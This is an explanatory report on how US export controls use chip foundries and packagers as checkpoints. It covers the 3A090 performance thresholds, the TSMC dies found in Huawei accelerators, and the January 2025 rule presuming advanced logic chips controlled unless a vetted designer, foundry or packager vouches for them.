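# Chip packaging firms as checkpoints in US export controls on AI chips

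## How an AI chip is made, packaged and controlled for export

The United States restricts exports of the most powerful AI chips, mainly to keep them from China. Factories in Asia make nearly all of these chips. One company, the foundry, makes the silicon, and often a second company, the packager, assembles it into a finished component. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls, issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). This rule gave packagers a formal role in the controls. It requires foundries and packagers to presume that every advanced logic chip they ship is a restricted AI chip for data centres, unless a trusted party vouches for it. A packager that US officials have vetted can be one of those parties, though BIS narrowed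 that role in November 2026.

Packagers became part of the export controls because they know how many dies go into each finished chip. A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and a finished chip, or package, may hold several. The packager puts the dies into the package, and the foundry may never learn how many it used.

### From design file to finished component

An accelerator is a processor that data centres use to train and run AI models. Its designer is usually a company such as Nvidia or AMD, which has no chip factory of its own. The designer produces a file, called a GDS file, that specifies the shape of every layer of the circuit. No physical chip exists yet, and only the designer knows how fast it should calculate, how many dies each product will hold, what memory will sit beside them and who is likely to buy it.

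The designer sends the file to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. BIS calls such companies "front-end fabricators". The largest is TSMC in Taiwan. The foundry turns the file into masks, which work like stencils, and spends several months building the circuits on round silicon wafers. One wafer holds about sixty dies the size of those in Nvidia's large accelerators, or hundreds of small ones. The foundry owns the wafers while it works on them and usually transfers ownership to the designer on delivery.

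The foundry holds the chip's design file, but BIS explained in the January 2025 rule that the contract may forbid the foundry to analyse it, and that an engineer who does open it will find it hard to judge the chip's performance. The foundry does know for certain which manufacturing process it used (the "node", such as 7 nanometres) and the area of the die. If the designer takes the wafers elsewhere for packaging, the foundry does not know what the finished product is.

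Wafer test comes next. Before anyone cuts the wafer, a machine presses fine needles onto the contacts of each die, runs electrical checks and records which dies work. The foundry, the packager or a specialist test company may do this, normally with a test program from the designer. The tester learns little about where the dies are going.

The packager then cuts up the wafer, mounts the good dies on a base that carries their wiring, connects them and seals the result. In most AI accelerators, one or more logic dies sit next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to keep them from sitting idle. The wafers generally arrive on consignment, meaning the designer still owns them and pays the packager for the work. A packager needs the outline of each die, the position of its contacts and a list of parts. It does not ordinarily need the circuit layout, which the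 designer has good reason to withhold. But it must know how many dies of each kind go into a package and whether HBM goes in with them.

In final test, the packager or a test company then runs the finished chips at working speed and sorts them by quality. The chips go next to the designer, or to a server maker or distributor the designer names. The packager knows little beyond the delivery address and cannot see later sales.

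The two largest packagers are ASE Technology Holding of Taiwan and Amkor Technology, which is based in Arizona but does much of its production in Korea and elsewhere in Asia. BIS included both on its first list of approved packagers in January 2025. Foundries also compete with them. TSMC packages many of the most powerful accelerators itself, so in those cases one company sees both the wafer and the finished part.

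Only the designer has full information about the chip, and the designer is also the party with a motive to misdescribe it if the real buyer is in China. BIS therefore decided to rely less on claims about performance and more on two things that manufacturers can check: the node, which the foundry already knows, and the number of transistors in the package, which the foundry and packager can work out together.

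### What the controls cover: 3A090.a

The controls themselves still turn on performance. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exports of goods and technology with both civil and military uses, include a list of controlled items, and the entry for the most powerful AI chips is 3A090.a. A chip falls under it in either of two ways:

- its total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more; or
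- its TPP is 1,600 or more and its performance density is 5.92 or more.

The two measures work like this:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second × bit length of the operation

Performance density = TPP ÷ area of the advanced logic dies in square millimetres

A multiply-accumulate, the basic step in AI arithmetic, is one multiplication followed by one addition. Datasheets count it as two operations, which is why the formula has a factor of 2. Multiplying the operations per second on a datasheet, in trillions, by the bit length therefore gives the TPP directly. BIS gives the example of a chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which has a TPP of 300 × 16 = 4,800, exactly at the threshold. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest resulting TPP counts.

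Nvidia's A100, launched in 2020, is rated at 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, for example, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. At 8 bits the rate doubles to 624 trillion and the TPP is the same. (Nvidia also advertises rates twice as high for "sparse" data, in which many of the numbers are zero, but TPP excludes them.) The A100's die measures 826 square millimetres, so its performance density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.04. The A100 therefore meets both tests, exceeding the first threshold by 4% and the density threshold by 2%.

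The density test covers smaller chips, because a buyer could otherwise assemble the same computing power from a larger number of compact, efficient processors, each with a TPP below 4,800. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 on 400 square millimetres of silicon has a density of 5, which keeps it out of 3A090.a but puts it in a lower tier, 3A090.b. On 300 square millimetres, the density is 6.7 and 3A090.a applies. Chips that were not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800, which covers a good deal of consumer hardware.

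Packaging matters because TPP is summed over every processing unit on the chip. A die with a TPP of 1,500 is outside both tiers, whatever its size, but four of them in one package have a total TPP of 6,000, well inside 3A090.a. A foundry could therefore make all four dies, measure each correctly and find that none is controlled.

### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and that a packager finishes in Malaysia or Korea may never enter the United States. The United States claims authority over it through the foreign direct product rule, which makes some foreign-made goods subject to the EAR because they were made with American technology. The rule has several versions. In the text published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the version for AI chips applies only when both the product and its destination meet certain conditions.

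On the product side, the item must be on a short list that includes 3A090 chips and computers containing them. It must also be linked to US technology in one of two ways. The chip may be the direct product of specified US-controlled technology or software, such as a design program. Or it may come from a plant where an essential piece of equipment (including test equipment) is the product of US technology or software. The second link covers nearly everything on the list because, as BIS observes, making chips at advanced nodes requires American tools. Moving the last production steps to another country does not remove this link, because the foundry's equipment has already established it. Notes to two related rules in the same regulation go further and define chip production to include assembly, testing and packaging.

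The rule's geographic reach has grown since 2022, when it applied to chips bound for China or Macau. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) extended it to three groups of countries, D:1, D:4 and D:5, with exceptions for close partners, and to companies anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. Group D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Since January 2025 the rule has covered chips going to any destination. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's account of the November 2026 rule, notes that BIS kept this worldwide reach even as it repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's global licensing plan for AI chips.

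The rule also covers technology that a company headquartered in China has developed for making a mask, wafer or die, so it can apply before any chip is made. If a Chinese designer used American software to lay out a 3A090 chip and then sent the file to a foundry in Taiwan, the file it exported would be subject to US law.

Many shipments that are subject to the EAR still need no licence. In a February 2025 correction, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) said that 3A090.a chips in general needed a licence for the three country groups, while chips under the new presumption for foundries and packagers needed one for every destination. A separate licence requirement, dating from November 2023, applies to companies from China and the other embargoed countries wherever they take delivery, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered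 Entities* (2026).

According to Morrison Foerster, in November 2026 BIS added licence requirements for advanced computing items going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but excluded recipients headquartered in the US. A controlled chip may still be able to go to a Malaysian packager without an individual licence, because BIS kept an exception for manufacturing. In its January 2025 form, that exception covered private companies that develop, produce or store such chips for others, as long as neither the company nor its parent was in an embargoed country. For 3A090.a chips, the designer also had to be approved by BIS or meet its criteria for trust.

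### The foundry's duty to check

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the first US controls on advanced AI chips for China in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). A company that ships a controlled chip without the necessary licence breaks the law, and the foundry is the first company to ship a chip made to order. The foundry therefore had to know whether its customer's design crossed the threshold. It depended largely on the customer for this information, and companies that commented on the rule asked BIS how they were supposed to check.

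BIS partly addressed this in October 2023. It set new thresholds, put 13 Chinese organisations involved in developing such chips on the Entity List, and added five "red flags" to its guidance for exporters. Exports to companies on the Entity List need a licence, which BIS usually refuses. A red flag is a warning sign in a transaction that the exporter must look into before going ahead with the sale.

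Red Flag 19, the one for foundries, applied when a foundry had "knowledge" that it was making, or seeking to make, a chip or larger component for a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, and that the product would contain both more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. The A100, with 54 billion transistors and HBM beside them, would have triggered the flag if a Chinese company had ordered the chip. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a foundry could not avoid the flag by not asking the obvious question. BIS stated explicitly that the flag did not apply without such knowledge.

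A foundry could estimate the transistor count by multiplying the density of its process by the area of the die, which tends to overestimate it, or by running standard software on the design file. If the foundry knew that several dies would share a package, it had to add up the transistors on the dies it was making, but did not have to include dies from other foundries.

Once the flag was raised, the foundry had to ask the customer for more information about the chip and determine the end use, the end user and the product's final destination country. It could clear the flag by establishing that the chip fell outside the controlled categories. A written certificate from another company in the supply chain could help with the separate question of whether US law applied, but BIS did not require one and warned that it did not replace the foundry's own checks. BIS encouraged foundries to try to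 settle the matter themselves first, but if doubt remained, the foundry was to ask BIS for an advisory opinion or apply for a licence.

The flag had gaps. The explanation that BIS published with it included customers with a parent company in China, but the regulation mentions only the customer's own headquarters. The 50-billion-transistor threshold was a bigger problem. In January 2025, after TSMC-made dies had turned up in Huawei accelerators, BIS conceded that a chip with fewer transistors can meet the 3A090 thresholds, and that the flag gave foundries no guidance on chips below that figure. BIS also described how a customer might exploit this by ordering a die just under the limit, then hiring a packager to build it into something that exceeds the 3A090 thresholds.

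## 2024: Chips made at TSMC turn up in Huawei accelerators

Since 2020, US rules have barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei, a Chinese electronics company on the Entity List that designs the Ascend line of AI accelerators. TSMC says it has supplied nothing to Huawei since mid-September 2020. In October 2024, a Canadian research firm took apart a recent Huawei accelerator and found a TSMC die.

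### From the teardown to the halt in shipments

On 22 October, Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies latest AI processors were made by TSMC* (2024) reported that TechInsights had opened at least one of Huawei's most powerful accelerators and that TSMC had made the Ascend 910B processor in it. TechInsights takes apart electronic products and sells its analyses to subscribers. It had not yet published its report, and the article relied on people familiar with the work.

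Within days of the find, Reuters reported that Huawei had ordered the chips through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TrendForce's *Huawei's Proxy Tactics for Advanced Chips Expose New U.S. Sanctions Loophole* (2024) relayed claims from industry sources that Huawei had used proxies of this kind to get around the sanctions. An older stockpile could also have explained the find, since Huawei reportedly bought huge quantities of chips before the 2020 cut-off. heise's *Surprise*, a German news report, gave the example of a laptop that Huawei launched at the end of 2023 with processors TSMC had made in 2020.

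Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. The main public evidence against that denial is that the chip TSMC made for Sophgo matched the one in Huawei's 910B, according to unnamed sources cited in Reuters' *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). The match ties the design to Sophgo's order but does not show how the dies got from Sophgo to Huawei.

TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo and notified the authorities. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC states that in October 2024 it told US and Taiwanese officials that a restricted company might have obtained one type of chip it had made for a customer. The report does not name Sophgo or Huawei. *TSMC panics after being identified as the maker of new Huawei chip* (Bicheno, 2024) cites a Reuters report that TSMC notified officials after learning of the TechInsights finding. On that account, TSMC's own checks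 had missed the diversion, and a private laboratory found it by examining a finished accelerator.

In November 2024, the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China any chips at 7 nanometres or below that could serve AI applications. It issued the order by letter, which lets BIS impose a licence requirement on a particular company without first publishing a rule. The order was simple to apply because TSMC did not need a customer's performance figures. But it bound only TSMC and covered only shipments to China, so it offered little protection against front companies in other countries.

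### How many dies TSMC made

The published figures are outside estimates. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, a US think tank, told Reuters that TSMC had made nearly three million chips to the Sophgo design in recent years and that they had probably ended up with Huawei. Reuters did not report how Heim arrived at the number. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated the order at roughly $500 million worth of wafers. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), repeated that figure in a letter to BIS and dated the diversion to 2023 and 2024.

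The two estimates are roughly consistent. At about sixty large dies per wafer, three million dies would take 50,000 wafers, so $500 million works out to $10,000 per wafer, or about $167 per die. Industry analysts usually put the price of a 7-nanometre wafer near $10,000. This is a rough check, because the number of dies per wafer depends on their exact size and some of them fail. The estimates also may not be independent, since both appeared within days of each other in April 2025 and may draw on the same information.

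Later figures from Congress add little. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote of "potentially millions" of chips and cited Reuters. Moolenaar gave the figure as "millions" and cited SemiAnalysis.

If Heim is right, the order was very large by Huawei's standards. *Teardowns find TSMC and Samsung parts in Huawei AI chips*, a Particle News digest of other outlets' reporting, gives Huawei's 2026 target as up to 1.6 million Ascend dies. Three million dies would be almost two years' supply at that rate.

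### Korean memory and an unidentified packager

The same dies were still appearing in Huawei products the following year. In August 2025, TechInsights (2025) announced that it had completed its first analyses of the Ascend 910C, the 910B's successor, which combines two compute dies in one package. Notebookcheck reported that TSMC had made the dies and that the HBM beside them was an older generation from the Korean manufacturers Samsung and SK Hynix. TSMC responded that the die was the one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, not a newer or more advanced one. This would be consistent with Huawei using up dies it had obtained before TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo.

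Samsung and SK Hynix both say they stopped selling to Huawei after the 2020 controls, so Huawei must have had the HBM in stock or bought it through someone else. Buying it through someone else was fairly easy until December 2024, because BIS had not yet controlled HBM as a product in its own right and a Chinese buyer that was not on the Entity List could generally order it.

Much less is known about the packaging. In the House Select Committee on China letter, Moolenaar described the route as the export of unpackaged dies. If that is correct, TSMC delivered wafers or loose dies, and another company mounted them next to the Korean memory. Neither Moolenaar nor the press reports on the teardowns identified that company or the country where it did the work. The packager may have been in China, beyond the practical reach of US officials, or it may have been an ordinary contractor in another country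 that did not know where the dies came from.

### The investigation of TSMC

The Commerce Department investigated TSMC's work for Sophgo, and in April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. US law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions. SemiAnalysis put that value at $500 million, which would make the maximum fine $1 billion, so the reported sum may reflect the legal maximum more than the likely penalty.

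Companies have settled comparable cases for much less. Seagate, an American maker of hard drives, paid $300 million in 2023, about 27% of the value of its shipments to Huawei, which were worth more than $1.1 billion. *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in 'illicit' sales* (Morales, 2026) reports that Bosch agreed to pay 50% of the value of its sales to Huawei. At those rates, a $500 million case would cost TSMC about $136 million or $250 million. But in February 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told senators that the reports about TSMC were "a huge concern", and in March Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised to raise fines dramatically.

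TSMC may have broken the export rules in two ways. First, its dies reached Huawei, which it can blame on Sophgo. Second, Sophgo is based in China, so if the dies met the 3A090 thresholds, TSMC needed a licence to ship them to Sophgo, even if Sophgo had kept every die.

The case still appears to be open. When the Commerce Department believes a company has broken the rules, it normally sends the company a proposed charging letter setting out the violations and the size of the penalty, and the company has 30 days to respond. By early December 2026, neither the department nor TSMC had announced a charge, a settlement or a fine. Notebookcheck's report that the United States had fined TSMC $1 billion appears to be based on a misreading of the April 2025 story. In its annual report published in 2026, TSMC lists a patent dispute as its only material legal proceeding and says it has been cooperating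 with the authorities' requests for information since October 2024. Moolenaar was still calling the penalty "potential" in August 2026. In a 16 November statement about a different investigation, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) counted seventeen people charged with smuggling chips under the Trump administration but did not mention TSMC.

### What TSMC could have known

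Several observers doubted that a foundry could make an AI processor for Huawei by accident. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* called it impossible for Huawei to pass off such a complex design as an intermediary's own. heise argued that TSMC would always realise what it was producing. Heim argued that the design was evidently for AI, so TSMC should not have made it for any company headquartered in China, particularly given the risk that Huawei would end up with it.

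TSMC says that foundries may be unable to independently verify a chip's performance and that they see little of what happens to it after delivery. A foundry's engineers could probably recognise a large die with connections for HBM as an AI processor. But the legal limits are on TPP and performance density, and a Chinese customer was free to order an AI processor that stayed below them. A customer could therefore admit that a chip was for AI and lie only about its speed.

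Red Flag 19, the warning sign BIS introduced in October 2023 for Chinese orders of large chips with HBM, might have caught the order, since Sophgo was openly Chinese. But part of the production may have predated the flag, and the reports on the case do not give the die's transistor count. At the transistor density of the A100, which was made on a similar node, a die would have to measure about 765 square millimetres to reach the flag's threshold of 50 billion transistors, and few chips are that large.

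### BIS's diagnosis

Members of Congress and press reports, including one by Reuters reporter Alexandra Alper, treat the January 2025 rule as a response to the discovery of Sophgo's chips in Huawei processors. BIS named no companies when it explained what had gone wrong, but it said the risk of designers misdescribing their chips was "not hypothetical", and the weaknesses it listed closely match the Sophgo case.

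One of them was the 50-billion-transistor threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave no worked example of a controlled chip below it, but the A100 again illustrates the problem. A chip with a third of the A100's computing power and area would have 18 billion transistors, a TPP of 1,664 and an area of about 275 square millimetres. Its performance density would still be 6.04, because computing power and area would have shrunk together. With a TPP above 1,600 and a density above 5.92, it would fall under 3A090.a, although its transistor count would be barely more than a third of the threshold.

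The 910C shows why BIS is concerned about foundries that do not control the packaging. Huawei's 910B contains one die and the 910C package contains two of the same kind, so a correct measurement of one die would have captured only half of the 910C's computing power.

Keeping the packaging in-house would not have fully solved the problem, because even a foundry with the right to analyse the design file would struggle to determine the chip's performance from it. To calculate TPP, an engineer would have to work out which shapes on the silicon form multiply-accumulate units, how many there are and how fast they will run. The customer may not decide that speed until after production.

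BIS therefore chose the node and the transistor count, which manufacturers can check without relying on the customer's honesty. But a transistor count does not distinguish a fast AI chip from a large processor for a network switch, and a presumption based on the node alone also covers phone and laptop chips. BIS accepted that its wider licence requirement could catch a "substantial number of low-risk transactions", and designed the ways of rebutting the presumption to let those through.

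### Would a packaging check have stopped the order?

If the January 2025 rule had applied in 2023, it would probably have stopped the order in the form Sophgo placed it. TSMC would have had to presume that Sophgo's die was a controlled chip, and Sophgo could not have counted as a trusted designer because its headquarters were in China. TSMC could then have shipped without a licence only if it had packaged the dies itself, outside China, and confirmed the transistor count, or if an approved packager had done so. Selling unpackaged dies for an unknown company to assemble would not have met either condition.

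In this scenario the shipment fails without the packager having to detect anything, because TSMC still has the wafers and no one it is allowed to rely on has vouched for the product.

Sophgo might have responded by hiring an approved packager. An honest packager would have had a good view of the product because it would have mounted every component itself. Tom's Hardware describes the Ascend 910 as a package with an AI processor, a second die for input and output, and four stacks of HBM. The packager would have been very unlikely to mistake this for a phone chip, and it would have had to include every advanced logic die in its count.

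Sophgo could still have got around the check. It could have shown the approved packager a product with one die and no HBM, obtained a low count, and sent later wafers of the same design to a different company. To prevent this, TSMC would have to make sure every batch reached the packager that had vouched for it. Huawei could also have chosen a front company in a country whose designers BIS was willing to trust, and the designer's own statement could then have replaced the packager's count.

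A transistor count also could not have revealed that Huawei was the real customer. Because Huawei is on the Entity List, it is illegal to supply it with even much weaker TSMC chips without a licence. A small Huawei chip ordered in Sophgo's name would have passed an honest count, and the packager would have sent it to whatever address Sophgo gave.

### Sixteen additions to the Entity List

On 15 January 2025, the day it released the rule, BIS also took the more traditional step of adding Sophgo to the Entity List, along with 15 other companies. Of the 16, 14 were listed under China and two under Singapore. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025), names only Sophgo. *TSMC Chips Found in Huawei AI Gear*, a report on the investor site GuruFocus, also names PowerAir Pte.

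BIS's stated reason was that the companies were "acting at the behest of Beijing" to advance China's production of its own advanced chips. BIS did not accuse Sophgo of supplying Huawei in the announcement, but TSMC could not resume work for Sophgo without a licence that BIS would be unlikely to grant.

A listing applies only to companies officials have already identified, so the next customer could avoid it by using a new name. In this case, the listing came after TSMC had made perhaps three million dies. Moolenaar wrote that TSMC had cut ties with other firms over similar concerns, which suggests that Sophgo may not have been the only suspicious customer.

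## January 2025: A presumption against advanced chips and three ways to rebut it

The new rule took effect on 16 January 2025, and foundries and packagers had to comply from 31 January. The presumption is in Note 1 to 3A090.a of the control list. BIS kept the performance thresholds for AI chips but reversed the default. Before the rule, a foundry could treat a chip as uncontrolled unless it had reason to think otherwise.

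### Which chips and which exporters

The presumption applies to what BIS calls "applicable advanced logic integrated circuits". These are logic chips made at the 16/14-nanometre node or below, or with non-planar transistors, which rise from the surface of the silicon instead of lying flat in it. The foundry always knows a chip's node and transistor type. Companies name their nodes differently, so BIS uses a chart in a 2016 industry roadmap to define 16/14 nanometres. The presumption covers most processors in recent phones and laptops. It does not cover memory chips or logic chips from older production lines, such as many of the controllers in cars and household appliances.

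A foundry or packager must presume that such a chip meets the 3A090.a thresholds and that its designer intended or marketed it for data centres. The second presumption rules out the exemption for weaker chips that are not for data centres, as well as two licence exceptions for more powerful ones. A foundry therefore cannot clear a phone processor simply by pointing out that it is for phones.

Only foundries and packagers have to apply the presumption. When Nvidia or a distributor sells a finished chip, it classifies the chip by its actual performance, as before. The presumption also doesn't cover chips already built into a server or other product with its own entry in the control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that the change would mainly affect foundries shipping to chip designers and packagers. The presumption covers transfers within a country as well as exports, so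 it applies even when TSMC sends wafers made in Taiwan to a packager there.

A chip stayed exempt under the new rule if BIS had examined it and, in the previous twelve months, exempted it from a licence requirement imposed by letter. This apparently covered any chips BIS had cleared under the letter it sent TSMC in November 2024.

### Who can vouch for a chip

Note 1 gives a foundry or packager three ways to rebut the presumption:

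| Route | Who signs | What the signer states |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | An approved or authorized designer | The chip's TPP and performance density, showing that it is outside 3A090.a |
| Foundry | A foundry that packages the chip itself, outside Macau and Group D:5 | The estimated number of transistors in the finished package is below the limit |
| Packager | An approved packager that packages the chip | The estimated number of transistors in the finished package is below the limit |

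The limit in 2025 was 30 billion transistors, with higher limits from 2027 for packages without HBM.

BIS introduced the rule because designers had misdescribed their chips, so it accepts figures only from designers it considers unlikely to lie. The first list of approved designers has 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, but also Boeing and the payments company Block. A committee of officials from several US agencies chose them after looking at their record on export controls, their ownership, where they are headquartered and their trade in chips. Other companies can apply, unless they or their ultimate parents are headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS believes such companies could come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information.

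An ordinary datasheet is enough for the designer route, regardless of the chip's transistor count. Broadcom, for example, can clear a very large network-switch processor by showing that its TPP is low, even though the chip has too many transistors for a packager to clear it.

Under the foundry route, the foundry packages the chip itself, so it knows which dies are inside and does not have to rely on the customer's word. There is no list of approved foundries, according to *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators*, a summary by the law firm WilmerHale. The only condition concerns where the foundry does the packaging.

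An independent packager has the same knowledge, but BIS accepts its word only after vetting the company. The agencies reviewed packagers case by case, using public and government information, and decided that those on the list would describe finished products accurately. BIS did not impose the location condition on them, arguing that a package below the transistor limit is very unlikely to be an advanced AI chip.

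The problem with this reasoning is timing. The foundry needs the packager's statement before it ships the wafers, when the package exists only as a plan from the customer. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chip industry's trade body, objected in *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025) that the packager can then only go by the planned design, and needs technical details from the foundry even for that.

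However, the packager must also rebut the presumption when it ships the finished chips, and by then it has mounted the dies and can count them. If the customer had added a second die to the design in the meantime, an honest packager would find out before shipping the chips. The check is therefore better than the association's objection suggests, provided the wafers go to the packager that signed.

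### Authorized designers and the foundry's reports

Most chip designers are not among the 33 approved companies. To avoid stopping their orders, BIS created a second category, the authorized designer, which no US official has to vet in advance. A company qualifies if:

- its headquarters are in Taiwan or a country in Group A:1 or A:5, which consist largely of US allies and partners;
- it is not located in Macau or a D:5 country and has no ultimate parent with headquarters there; and
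- it agrees to give the foundry certain information, which the foundry passes on to BIS.

BIS noted that designers from these places account for the vast majority of foundries' revenue. Most orders could therefore go ahead without a licence or a transistor count. The packager's statement matters mainly for the remaining customers, such as designers in China and Malaysia.

BIS meant the category to be temporary. Under the January 2025 text, a company could qualify on these terms until 13 April 2026. After that it also had to apply for approved status, and it would lose its authorized status 180 days after applying. BIS later moved the April date to 31 December 2026 in its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026).

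In return for this lighter treatment, foundries must send BIS quarterly reports on authorized designers. The foundry must name the designer and a contact person, list the products and model numbers, state how many chips it sold and attach a customer-vetting form. Packagers don't have to file these reports, even when they package the same chips. BIS explained that only a few foundries can make 3A090.a chips, so collecting the information from them is less burdensome than collecting it from the much larger number of designers and packagers. It reserved the right to demand reports about approved packagers if they raised concerns.

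It is unclear whether the foundry must keep reporting a chip once the designer's datasheet has cleared it. The reporting duty applies to chips that are in 3A090.a or presumed to be, and a cleared chip is arguably neither. But BIS wrote that authorized designers can rebut the presumption if their foundries comply with the reporting rules. That condition would make little sense if foundries could leave every cleared chip out of their reports, so the cautious course is to include them.

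The vetting form has 21 yes-or-no questions. The foundry must check, for example, whether the customer:

- lacks a website, or has a phone number with the wrong country code;
- shares an address with a military facility;
- has senior managers or engineers in common with a company on a US restricted-party list;
- is ordering more chips than a company of its size would need;
- wants the chips delivered to a freight forwarder as their final destination; or
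- is paying more than the market price.

A "yes" counts against the customer, and the foundry must write down how it resolved the problem. If it cannot resolve the problem, it has a red flag and must investigate further before shipping.

A carefully prepared front company could answer many of these questions convincingly, since a website and a matching phone number cost little. The questions about staff, order size and price are more useful because an order like Sophgo's is hard to disguise as the work of a small start-up, but they take research to answer. BIS estimated that the new applications and reports would involve 1,704 submissions and 385 hours of work, or about 14 minutes each, which is enough time to fill in a form but not to investigate who is behind a company.

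### What a failed rebuttal costs

If no eligible party vouches for the chip, the foundry or packager must follow all the licence rules for 3A090.a, even if the chip is nowhere near the thresholds. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, co-written by a former TSMC lawyer for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, warns that officials could refuse the export of an ordinary chip merely because the exporter could not get a reliable statement about it.

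BIS also limited the exceptions for manufacturing and for shipments to companies in countries that are close US partners. For 3A090.a chips, both covered only products of approved and authorized designers, so an exporter cannot use either one for a chip whose designer BIS does not trust to describe it.

A third exception, for small quantities, did not have this condition. According to Cleary Gottlieb, a law firm, it allowed a customer outside the embargoed countries to receive chips with a combined TPP of up to 26.9 million a year, or about 5,600 chips with a TPP of 4,800 each. It covered only direct sales to the final recipient, not transfers within a country, so it could not replace the manufacturing exception.

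For chips going to China, the loss was nearly final in 2025, because BIS reviewed license applications with a presumption of denial. In January 2026, BIS moved to case-by-case review for some commercially available chips with a TPP below 21,000, subject to conditions that include a limit on memory bandwidth (BIS, 2026).

BIS forecast only 375 additional licence applications a year, even though the presumption covers most of the world's advanced logic chips. The forecast makes sense only if, for nearly every order, exporters can rebut the presumption by one of the three routes or use an exception.

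### Where foundries needed a licence in practice

Note 1 places a chip in 3A090.a, and other rules determine where 3A090.a chips need a licence. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued two days before the foundry rule, created a worldwide licence requirement for them.

Foundries and packagers had to follow the worldwide requirement for presumed chips from 31 January 2025, while most of the AI Diffusion Rule was to apply from 15 May. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, and Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told staff not to enforce it, according to A&O Shearman's *AI diffusion rule rescinded*. The general worldwide requirement therefore never came into operation, although the requirement for presumed chips had formally applied for about three and a half months.

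The presumption itself survived. BIS amended Note 1 in April 2026, which it would have had little reason to do if it considered the note void. But because the worldwide licence requirement was not being enforced, a foundry that failed to rebut the presumption knew that its chip was controlled but had no clear statement of where it needed a licence.

In *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, BIS confirmed that the November 2023 licence requirement for companies from Macau and D:5 countries still applied. A foundry in Taiwan therefore needed a licence to send a chip presumed to fall under 3A090.a to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. BIS's follow-up, *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), added that the requirement also applied to computers and other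 products containing 3A090.a chips.

Lawyers read the rest of the policy differently. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* concludes that BIS was not enforcing the requirement for shipments outside Macau and Group D:5, unless the recipient had its headquarters or ultimate parent there. But a passage of the guidance quoted by Holland & Knight (2026) refers to destinations that had needed a licence before the AI Diffusion Rule, which also included Groups D:1 and D:4. A careful foundry would have kept applying for licences for all three groups. Neither Crowell & Moring nor Baker McKenzie discusses presumed chips separately, so foundries had to infer that BIS would treat those chips like other 3A090.a chips.

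If that inference is right, BIS had stopped enforcing the licence requirement in many of the places where the presumption should have been most useful. BIS wrote the rule partly against shell companies and intermediaries outside China. Suppose a shell company in Malaysia hid its Chinese owner and ordered chips that nobody could vouch for. The foundry would have had to presume that the chips were controlled, but in practice it could probably have sent them to Malaysia without a licence. The Chinese ownership would have triggered the licence requirement only if someone had discovered it.

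A foundry that shipped presumed chips without a licence on this basis took some legal risk, because it was relying on BIS's promise not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. On 12 May 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, decided in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the May 2025 press release was itself a rule that BIS should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, and Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) noted that BIS had not yet removed it from the regulations.

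### Four chips under the 2025 rule

The first example is an Nvidia accelerator that TSMC makes in Taiwan and sends to a packager there. Nvidia's status as an approved designer only lets TSMC rely on its figures, and those show a TPP far above 4,800. The chip also has too many transistors for either of the other two routes. It falls under 3A090.a with or without the presumption. Nvidia's status also makes the chip eligible for the manufacturing exception, so TSMC can send the wafers to the packager without an individual licence, but it still needs one for shipments to China.

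A Taiwanese start-up whose security-camera chip has a TPP of, say, 400 has an easier time. The start-up is not on BIS's list, but it is headquartered in Taiwan and has no Chinese parent, so it becomes an authorized designer by agreeing to supply the information for the foundry's reports. The foundry and the packager can then both use its datasheet to rebut the presumption. Because nobody needs to count the transistors, the start-up can use a packager that BIS has never vetted. This route is weak because it depends on the start-up being what it claims to be.

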